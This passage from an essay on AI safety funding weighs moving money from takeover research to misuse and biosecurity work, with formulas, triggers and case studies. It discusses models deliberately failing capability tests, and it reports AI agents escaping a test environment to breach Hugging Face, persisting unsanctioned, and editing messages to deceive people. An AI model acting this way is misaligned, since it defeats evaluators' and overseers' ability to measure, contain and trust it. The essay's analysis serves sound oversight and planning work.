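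The published evidence is uneven too. Uuk and colleagues warn that assessments may systematically lag behind the newest models. An estimate based on old models will tend to overstate what current ones lack. They also note that loss of control can appear less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. Criminals who use a model to write malware leave victims and police reports, but a takeover leaves no evidence until it is under way. If the funder demands the same quality of evidence for every risk, it will shift effort towards misuse whether or not the premise is true.

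The hardest distortion to correct is that models may recognise a test and fail it on purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Righetti that failing a dangerous-capability test is more informative than passing it, because a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, while one that can may still be of little practical help. This holds only if the model was trying to pass. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was more cautious, concluding that tests were in general not yet sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

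How much deliberate failure matters depends on the funder's initial estimate. Suppose the funder puts the chance that current models have the capability at 10 percent, and a test would detect it 80 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. After a test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If half of the capable models would deliberately fail the test, it falls only to about 7 percent, a difference that hardly affects *p*. For a funder that starts at 50 percent, the chance falls to 17 percent without deliberate failure but only to 39 percent with it, which is a serious problem.

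Deliberate failure on a test would also be evidence against the premise that current models lack the capabilities needed for sudden takeover, because a model that hides an ability to use it later already predicts how people will respond to its actions. Tests of foresight may therefore be least reliable on the models that have it. A model might also underperform for a less alarming reason, that training happened to reward low scores on certain kinds of question, and the score alone can't distinguish this from deliberate failure.

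Researchers disagree about whether models have the self-knowledge that failing on purpose might require. Uuk and colleagues rated eight properties, and situational awareness was the only one whose evidence changed direction depending on how strictly they scored the studies. They rated it "highly implausible" under strict scoring and "weakly plausible" under lenient scoring. Later models have shown much more awareness of being tested, so the lenient rating now looks more accurate.

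*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure. The safety case it discusses therefore uses safeguards that don't depend on measuring capability. Its monitoring examines the code an agent produces, and its physical barriers work the same way however capable the agent is. A funder that distrusts its own *p* can similarly favor work with a high residual value, for which an error in *p* makes little difference.

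## How much to move, how fast, and when to move it back

A funder can use break-even confidence to decide where the next dollar should go, but not how many dollars to move, because funders pay for the best projects in each agenda first. As money moves out of takeover work, each project that loses funding is better than the last, and each new project funded elsewhere is worse. The funder should stop once another dollar would do equal good in either place.

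### How the shares change with confidence

Suppose that doubling the money spent on an agenda always adds the same amount of value, whether the budget goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $40 million to $80 million. Value then grows with the logarithm of spending. The funder spends *x* million of its $100 million on takeover work and the rest elsewhere. It gives takeover work three times the weight of the alternative if the premise is false, and the residual value *r* is 0.1. The expected value of the whole budget is

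*W* ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*), where *W* = 3[1 − *p*(1 − *r*)].

The next dollar adds *W*/*x* in takeover work and 1/(100 − *x*) elsewhere. The best split makes these equal, so

*x* = 100*W*/(*W* + 1).

With *p* at 0.26, *W* is about 2.30, and takeover work gets 2.30/3.30 of the budget, or about $70 million. The last column of the table shows how much the budget would have to increase, with the split left at 75 to 25, to do as much good as the move.

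| *p* | *W* | Takeover work | Other work | Worth of moving, as extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | $75 million | $25 million | None |
| 0.26 | 2.30 | $70 million | $30 million | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | $62 million | $38 million | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | $36 million | $64 million | 39% |

Even at *p* = 1, takeover work would keep about $23 million, because the first few projects in any agenda are much better than the last few.

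A funder that starts at 75 to 25 is balanced for *p* = 0, so any rise in *p* justifies a small move. At *p* = 0.26, the funder should move about $5 million, for a gain worth about $700,000 a year. If abandoned projects and staff time would cost more than that, the funder should keep its current split.

A second funder might spend only $40 million on takeover work and $60 million elsewhere. If the premise is false, the same weights make this funder's next takeover dollar worth 4.5 times as much as a dollar spent elsewhere, and the break-even confidence is 0.86. At *p* = 0.26, this funder should put more money into takeover work. The two funders could therefore agree about what current models lack and still move money in opposite directions.

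The logarithm is an assumption. If value grew with the square root of spending instead, returns would fall off more slowly, and the same weights would give takeover work $90 million at *p* = 0, $84 million at 0.26 and $25 million at 0.9. Some projects, such as a biosecurity laboratory, also have a minimum size, so a funder may have to move $5 million to one place or not at all.

### What the rest of the field spends

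Returns diminish as the field spends more, and its spending has grown very fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s best guesses at what the main philanthropic funders give add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants went from $30 million to $65 million to more than $150 million over the same years.

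The number of people has grown more slowly. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research, though such counts rely heavily on guesses from staff pages. AI companies also do safety work that no list of grants includes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic called the estimate conservative. Computing power is also a poor measure of research that depends mainly on people.

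These totals complicate the argument for small moves. Suppose the whole field spends $1.8 billion, with 75% going to takeover work and 25% to other work, and the same weights apply. At *p* = 0.26, the field should move about $96 million out of takeover work. If no other funder moved, a funder with $75 million in takeover work should move all of it, because $75 million is too little to exhaust the better opportunities elsewhere. But if every funder moved its proportional share, this one should move only $5 million.

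So the funder has to find out what other funders intend. Most of them read the same evaluations, and several may react to the same report in the same month. One large grant can also outweigh anything this funder does. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation working on alignment. The field's split between takeover and everything else is also unknown, because many grants serve both. A funder that moved its whole takeover budget on a guess about that split would take a large risk, when it could probably get the same gain by phoning two or three colleagues.

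A growing budget makes the move easier. If the budget rises from $100 million to $107 million and all of the increase goes to other work, takeover work's share falls to 70 percent and nobody loses a grant. More money may well arrive. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the total will go to AI safety. A funder that expects such money has a weak case for closing anything this winter.

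### Which moves can be undone

New grants are the easiest to redirect. If takeover grants run for three years and end at different times, about $25 million of the $75 million comes up for renewal each year, and moving $5 million would redirect a fifth of that. The affected grantees would lose renewals they had not been promised.

Long grants reduce this freedom, but grantees need them. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. The funder can balance flexibility against this need by giving longer grants to work that stays valuable whether *p* is high or low. Research on training incentives, which keeps most of its value in both cases, can have three years of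 funding. A project that makes sense only if *p* is high, or only if it is low, should have one year.

A shortage of staff at the funder can also limit how fast money moves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that money often sits in an account because nobody has time to investigate where it should go. The organisation closed one call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders of new projects instead. One commenter objected that five well-known organisations could each absorb another $10 million. Someone from Coefficient Giving declined to discuss particular organisations, but replied that a good group can still be short of money because, for example, it is waiting in the queue or the extra money would do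 less good there than Coefficient Giving requires.

For a funder with a handful of grantmakers, moving one from takeover risk to biosecurity may matter more than moving $5 million. The grantmaker can move back, but after a year away they will have missed much of what happened in the field they left.

Closing a team is the hardest move to reverse, because its members take other jobs and AI companies pay far more than most grantees can. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that US professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn a median of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who set out the accumulative route to catastrophe, is among those who have left universities for an AI company. Junior staff would be easier to replace, since research fellowships expected to train 2,000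 to 2,500 people in 2026, but a new team also needs someone who knows which experiments failed last time. A reasonable guess is that rebuilding a team of ten until it produces results would take a year to eighteen months, or longer if the leader has gone.

Political work can be harder still to redirect. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how American AI safety groups joined a very broad alliance to defeat a ban on state AI laws. He argues that the alliance was good at blocking legislation, but that it includes child-safety groups and labour unions that would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. A group that has spent two years earning those allies can't drop them when *p* changes. Leicht dislikes the alliance's choices, but this constraint holds whether or not he is right about the bill it opposed.

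### Which skills transfer

A funder loses less by moving money if the people it already funds can do the new work. Engineers who build monitors for AI agents already know most of what they need to detect human intruders, and could probably switch in weeks. Ryan Greenblatt went from controlling misbehaving models at Redwood Research to investigating the attack on Hugging Face without having to change professions. People who design tests for scheming can design tests of persuasion or planning. Interpretability researchers can look for loyalties that someone has hidden in a model using much the same methods they use to look for the model's own aims.

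Moving machine-learning researchers into biosecurity is harder, because they can help filter training data but can't run a vaccine trial. Someone who has spent five years on the mathematics of superintelligent agents has few obvious kinds of other work to move to. Mathematicians can move into AI safety, however. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to do so.

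Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives a general reason to prefer resources that can be redirected. People foresee distant threats poorly, so specific work done early often addresses the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Ord thought such work could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Money, influence and trained people lose much less value, because they can go wherever they turn out to be needed.

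Ord also gave reasons to act early. Correcting a wrong course is more valuable the sooner it happens, and so is training or recruiting people. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage must end before the next can begin, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of the effect of serial depth. He added that a field may need some specific research early on just to learn whether a risk is real, and the planning tests that the funder wants are research of this kind.

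### Lead time and the pace of progress

In 2014 Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which meant that specific research could wait. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gives a median of 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He wants people to hedge against an early arrival, but suspects that those who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he saw a 1 in 5 chance of such AI arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

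If the chance is constant over time, 1 in 5 over five years comes to about 4 percent a year. The example used here assumes a 50 percent chance each year that the missing capability arrives. The two figures are for different events, since a system could plan against opponents long before it doubled the pace of science, but a funder should know which event it is planning around. Ord also wrote before the summer's incidents and before anyone outside the companies had measured the pace of their research.

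METR has since done so for one of them. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, saw figures on how the company trains its models and results from unreleased ones, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

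Readers have to take much of this on trust. Mowshowitz recounts that METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the cuts leave the funder with little to rely on except METR's judgement.

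The published evidence has known weaknesses. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The figure could also be too low for the months ahead if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

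The study doesn't measure foresight about opponents. But at twice the pace, a two-year grant spans about four years of progress at the old pace, with a range from 2.6 to 6. If the missing capability also arrives twice as fast, at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.5, the chance that it stays absent for two years falls from 37 percent to 14 percent, *p* falls from 0.26 to about 0.10, and takeover work's share goes back up from $70 million to $73 million.

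Faster progress also changes which takeover work is worth funding. If the capability arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year, a one-year project has a 61 percent chance of finishing first, and a four-year project has a 14 percent chance. At a rate of 1, the chances fall to 37 percent and 2 percent. Late results can still help, because a capable model might not attempt a takeover immediately. But a funder that believes METR should worry less about the split between takeover and misuse, and more about how much of its takeover money is in projects that won't finish until 2030.

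### Writing a trigger

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts a specified change in allocation. Developers have used the same idea to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. People who expect X soon can sign this commitment to get the safeguards, and people who don't can sign it too because they think they are only agreeing to run some tests.

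Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they succeed, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers can approximate it by having novices make a harmless substance that poses similar difficulties, by studying where a human adviser helps most, or by asking the model questions that are easier than the real task. A pass means less when the test is easier to run, so he recommends a buffer, with the commitment taking effect when tests suggest the capability is near. He also wants skilled testers to try hard to get the best performance out of the model, and to keep the test problems off the public web so that the model cannot have memorised them.

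The funder can use the same form with money in place of safeguards. The table gives three sample triggers for the missing capability, with suggested levels.

| What to measure | Level | Who checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on private problems about how opponents and institutions respond to unusual actions, with one attempt and no feedback | The best model reaches 80 percent of the score of experienced professionals | An evaluator with no grants at stake, every six months | The funder recalculates *p*, stops moving money out of takeover work and returns what the new *p* requires |
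| Conduct of agents in a real incident | Agents prepare in advance for the response of people who are trying to stop them, and keep operating for 48 hours after that response begins | Outside investigators with the full records | The funder freezes all moves for 60 days and repeats the estimate |
| Pace of capability progress at a leading developer | An outside estimate puts it at twice the earlier pace or more | A group with access to unreleased models, yearly | The funder raises the arrival rate and favours takeover work with short lead times |

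The 80 percent level in the planning test is meant to leave time to rebuild the work before models match the professionals. If returning the money takes three months and the grantee needs nine more to hire, a trigger set at the professionals' level goes off a year late. Faster progress calls for a larger buffer because models improve more in that year.

Persistence counts toward the incident trigger only while people are trying to stop the agents. The agents at OpenAI kept going for weeks, but for most of that time nobody was trying to remove them. Agents that predicted and survived a determined effort to shut them down would have shown something the OpenAI agents did not.

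### How triggers fail

According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so highly that the tests no longer show further improvement. Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. The funder's evaluator should therefore keep a harder set of problems in reserve and introduce it before the first set saturates.

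A result may cross the trigger level without anyone noticing. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in coverage that the company had not noticed earlier. A yearly drill would catch some failures of this kind. Someone could give the evaluator a made-up result above the trigger level and check whether anyone at the funder responds.

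People can also change the level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change its 2026 safety policy at any time, and that the new version broke promises that people had relied on. He reads the policy as a plan of action that Anthropic asks others to trust. A programme director who has just hired three biosecurity experts will also look for reasons to discount a score of 81 percent. The funder should publish the level and let nobody change it within six months of a result.

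A company that controls the evidence can also make a trigger useless to outsiders, whatever its motives. For the third sample trigger, the funder has to decide now whether it would accept a conclusion from METR with most of the evidence removed. It probably should, because the alternative is no trigger, but it could make a smaller move than it would if it could read the evidence. Outside review can also improve the record. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and expected the company to revise its public version to match.

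Triggers don't suit some dangers. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best where prevention is feasible and the harm comes in a few discrete catastrophes. Where harm builds up over many smaller incidents, he would rather notice the trend and react. Gradual takeover is the second kind of danger, since no single ministry's decision to automate an office would justify moving $5 million. For that risk, the funder needs a regular review with no fixed threshold, and has to accept that the review will be easier to dispute than a trigger would be.

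### When a trigger may already have gone off

Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the first of three stronger unreleased models had finished training in July. By November METR's estimate of the speedup was about 2, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the study and the company's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

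The answer depends partly on the definition. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. If the right figure is 1.3, the company is well short, and if it is 3, the company passed the threshold some time ago. Anthropic has promised its own report on where it stands. For now, nobody outside the company can tell whether the trigger has been met, and the same would be true of the third sample trigger if the funder had written it in the summer.

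*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that AI developers act as if they had written their commitments some years ago, and do now whatever they would have promised then. It argues that a sensible person in 2020 might have asked for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and that companies should pause because models have since shown it. But anyone writing a 2020 promise today knows what happened afterwards, and can choose one whose condition has just been met. A funder that kept its old memos can do better, because it can look up what it said in January would change its mind.

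Without such a record, the funder can treat the missed trigger as a probability. If it thinks there is an even chance that the missing capability is now arriving at a rate of 1 a year rather than 0.5, then *p* is the average of 0.26 and 0.10, or 0.18, and takeover work should get about $72 million. The funder would then move out $3 million instead of $5 million. It loses very little by waiting on the other $2 million, because the gain from the whole move was small. It could lose a great deal by closing a team during those months, so it should not do anything like that until someone has settled whether the trigger went off. The funder should also set a date for settling this, so that the question does not stay under review indefinitely.

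### A two-year schedule

The schedule below starts in January 2027 with a budget of $100 million, with $75 million of it going to takeover work. The events are invented, and the shares follow from the formula.

| Date | What the funder learns | *p* | Takeover work |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The speed trigger may have gone off | 0.18 | $72 million |
| October 2027 | Two new generations of models do no better on the private planning problems | 0.35 | $67 million |
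| April 2028 | A new model reaches the level on those problems | 0.20 | $71 million |
| July 2028 | A second evaluator gets the same result with different problems | 0.025 | $75 million |

In January the funder lets $3 million of takeover grants expire, choosing projects that would not finish before 2030. It spends the money on one-year grants for repairing software in small hospitals, and tells the hospitals that renewal depends on a test unrelated to them. One-year grants are poorly suited to hiring, so the money goes to contractors and equipment. One grantmaker starts spending half their time on biosecurity. The funder also pays two evaluators to write planning problems and asks them not to discuss the problems with each other.

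By October the models have had two chances to improve and haven't. The funder now puts the probability that current systems lack the capability at 0.95, and the probability that it stays absent for two more years at 0.46, both higher than before. Multiplying these by 0.8, the probability that takeover needs the capability, gives a *p* of 0.35. The funder moves another $5 million as grants expire, still for one year at a time. The programme director suggests closing a small team that works on theory for superintelligent agents, but the funder only cuts the team's budget for visitors and conferences.

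The reversal begins in April 2028, when the test comes back positive. The test detects the capability 80 percent of the time when it is there and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, so the chance that current systems lack it drops from 95 percent to about 54 percent. That brings *p* down to 0.20, and the funder moves $4 million back to takeover work, using money from grants that are ending anyway. In July the second evaluator's result lowers the chance that the models lack the capability to 7 percent, and the funder returns the remaining $4 million. It would have been less sure if both evaluators had used the same problems, because a model that had seen the answers would have passed both tests even without the capability.

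The funder moved at most $8 million, for about six months. The hospitals keep their repaired software, and the half-time grantmaker returns to takeover work with some useful contacts in public health. If the funder had closed the theory team in October and started rebuilding it in April, the new team would have produced its first results in the second half of 2029 at the latest estimate, more than a year after the models passed the test.

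## What happened when priorities followed missing capabilities

None of the best-documented choices of this kind closely matches the funder's decision. The nearest are three decisions from 2025. The British government renamed and refocused its AI institute, OpenAI separated the risks it tracks from those it only researches, and Google DeepMind chose which future capabilities to prepare for.

Three decisions are too few to show how often such choices go wrong. Even if all three had turned out well, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They do show how well each organisation's stated reason held up over the next year or two, which is useful to a funder about to write down its own reason.

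### Britain's move from safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

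In a written statement ten days later, published in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better described what the team had always done. He didn't argue that models lacked any capability, so the change is less of a precedent for moving effort from takeover to misuse than it looks. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves, and said the country must not ignore them.

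AISI kept working on those risks. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in control and alignment as well as in preventing misuse. When AISI published its research agenda in 2025, its alignment team wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence. In February 2026 AISI announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million.

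AISI also kept testing for skills that a model would need to escape human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to, but AISI had no evidence that they tried to replicate or underperform unprompted. AISI reported that, on its main replication benchmark, models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves to new machines and keeping access. Agents outside such tests have had much more trouble earning money, so the simplified environments probably overstated how well models can do this.

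The most informative result came from a test with a different purpose. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an old and a new practice network for cyberattacks when agents began acting against real people, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. One agent edited its earlier messages after someone publicly challenged it. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

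AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, that it could resume most of its testing. Weak containment had interrupted work on misuse for about two months. A funder that moves money from controlling agents to studying cyberattacks may find that the cyberattack research can't run safely without the control work.

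### OpenAI's tracked and researched risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must add safeguards to its models. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version introduced five conditions that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely:

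1. There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI put several other capabilities into a second group, to research until it could assess them better. These included autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. An earlier version of the framework had tracked both under model autonomy. OpenAI said it made the change because its accounts of how these capabilities would cause harm were "not yet sufficiently mature".

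That reason concerns how well people understand a danger, not how far away it is. Sudden takeover would have trouble meeting the second condition, since nobody can safely test for it. Gradual takeover would also have trouble meeting the fifth, because people can reverse most of its steps until they have taken too many. A funder that copied these conditions would tend to favour risks that are easy to measure and happen fast.

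OpenAI did warn in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) and monitors, which would make every other risk harder to track. Fifteen months later, that danger materialised when agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI seems to have failed in where it applied its safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explained that it had mainly monitored internal products and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. No published evidence shows that this gap existed because autonomy was a research category, but the framework set few firm deadlines for those categories. OpenAI would decide on further milestones for long-range autonomy as the category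 matured, though it already required a report on safeguards against misaligned models once a model had strong enough skills in a tracked category.

Cybersecurity had a fixed threshold with a consequence attached. When OpenAI judged on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level, it extended monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated a model Critical. The threshold was not the only reason for the response, because the Hugging Face attack had already made the company more cautious. Still, a research category without a fixed consequence is easy to neglect, so the funder should set a trigger for action on any risk it postpones.

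Adding the safeguards late delayed training and took substantial computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI monitored every internal deployment that used tools and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

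OpenAI removed persuasion from the 2025 framework altogether, saying that many of its dangers needed solutions from society. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the need for a wider response doesn't relieve the company of its own part. Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. That document also gave loss of control its own risk levels, most of them still exploratory. The rules made OpenAI return to risks it had dropped or left to research, but they couldn't provide good tests for them.

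### Google DeepMind's preparation for future capabilities

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on technical safety sorts dangers by cause. *Risk Areas*, a summary of the report, lists four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. These categories can cover a capability that nobody has thought of, which a list of known weapons would leave out.

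The company also has a separate framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches the framework's capability levels. Preparing in advance is a better rule for the funder than going by what models can do today, because a capability they lack can still justify work now.

The report on technical safety concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that these are the most significant risks a developer can address. It argues that structural risks, including the gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, need a broader response from society. Leaving those risks to others is sensible only if somebody else works on them.

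Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to sharpen its definitions of the most dangerous capabilities, and again in April 2026 to add a further set of capability levels to track in some fields. These revisions don't show whether the framework tracks the right capabilities.

### Did the warnings come in time?

Postponing work on a danger is much safer if clear warning signs appear before serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have long expected this to be true of AI. When they reviewed their position in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they conceded that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, had trusted companies to take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast some skills could improve while others lagged. Their main example of the last mistake was cybersecurity.

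Narayanan and Kapoor kept their central claim, which they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents became public knowledge while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public got angry even though the damage was small. Narayanan and Kapoor left open whether companies would really change, and treated that as a test of their theory.

Many AI safety researchers interpret the same events in the opposite way, as a failure of alignment that will get harder to catch as agents learn to reason covertly. They can also point to how OpenAI's staff handled warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, and the main attack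 began eleven days later.

OpenAI did not yet know of its role in the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

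Even frequent warnings may therefore leave most dangers unstopped. As an invented example, if nine in ten dangers came with a warning, but staff recognised half of the warnings and acted in time on half of those, they would stop only about 22 percent of the dangers. In OpenAI's case, staff saw the warning, but work continued.

Later signs may also be harder to detect. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* had described new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests missed in a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI caught these failures early by watching the model during limited internal use, and then paused access.

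Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the signs in the summer of 2026 came before any serious harm, and both OpenAI and AISI changed how they worked afterwards. But this is a reason to fund monitoring and people with the authority to stop a test, and it gives funders little reason to cut such work and wait for the next sign.

### When the money doesn't arrive

Governments make the opposite error with pandemic preparedness, where they see the danger clearly and still don't pay to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this example in another essay in AI as Normal Technology. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

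Five percent of the world economy was then more than $4 trillion. Even at $2 per person a year, preparing for pandemics would have paid for itself by preventing one that costly every 250 years, before counting any lives saved. Yet governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Even after Covid-19, they provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation.

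This happened without anyone taking money from pandemic work, and concern about AI takeover didn't cause it. The case matters here because the argument for moving money depends on the money reaching something useful. If a finance ministry cuts a takeover programme because it considers biological risks more pressing, the savings may go to roads or tax cuts.

The break-even calculation can include this. Let *q* be the share of the withdrawn money that reaches the better use. Moving it then does more good only if

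*p* > (1 − *q*/*k*) / (1 − *r*).

With *k* at 1.5 and *r* at 0.1, the premise must be at least 37 percent likely to justify moving the money if all of it arrives, and 74 percent likely if half does. With *k* at 3, those thresholds are 74 and 93 percent. A foundation that controls its own budget can keep *q* close to 1. A civil servant who recommends a cut usually can't, and so should ask for the new programme's budget in the same decision.

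Public attention won't necessarily direct the money well either. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the summer's hacks received far less coverage than a later resignation accompanied by predictions of human extinction. The difference in coverage is in some tension with their own description of a fierce public reaction to the hacks, and it weakens the hope that visible small harms will lead governments to fund defences against larger ones.

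### A cut in February 2026, judged in the autumn

Suppose a funder read in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long, and therefore moved $20 million from takeover work to repairing widely used software. By July, agents at OpenAI had been working without direction for weeks, so the funder's reason would have stopped being true after about five months.

The cut probably wouldn't have changed what happened at OpenAI. The company hadn't applied existing methods that could have prevented the attack, so another research grant in February would have made little difference by July. What the funder lost by the autumn depends on which work it cut.

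| What the funder cut | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New grants for control research | Little lost yet, because the new staff would only just be starting |
| An established control team | Missing during the summer's investigations, and back at work around September 2027 |
| Theory for superintelligent agents | Nothing visible lost, because any results were years away |

The most serious loss would have been the established team. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from Wijk and colleagues, three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Few others could have done that work at short notice. If the funder reversed its mistake after seven months, in September 2026, it might need three months to restore the funding, and the grantee might need another nine to hire, leaving a gap of nineteen months in total.

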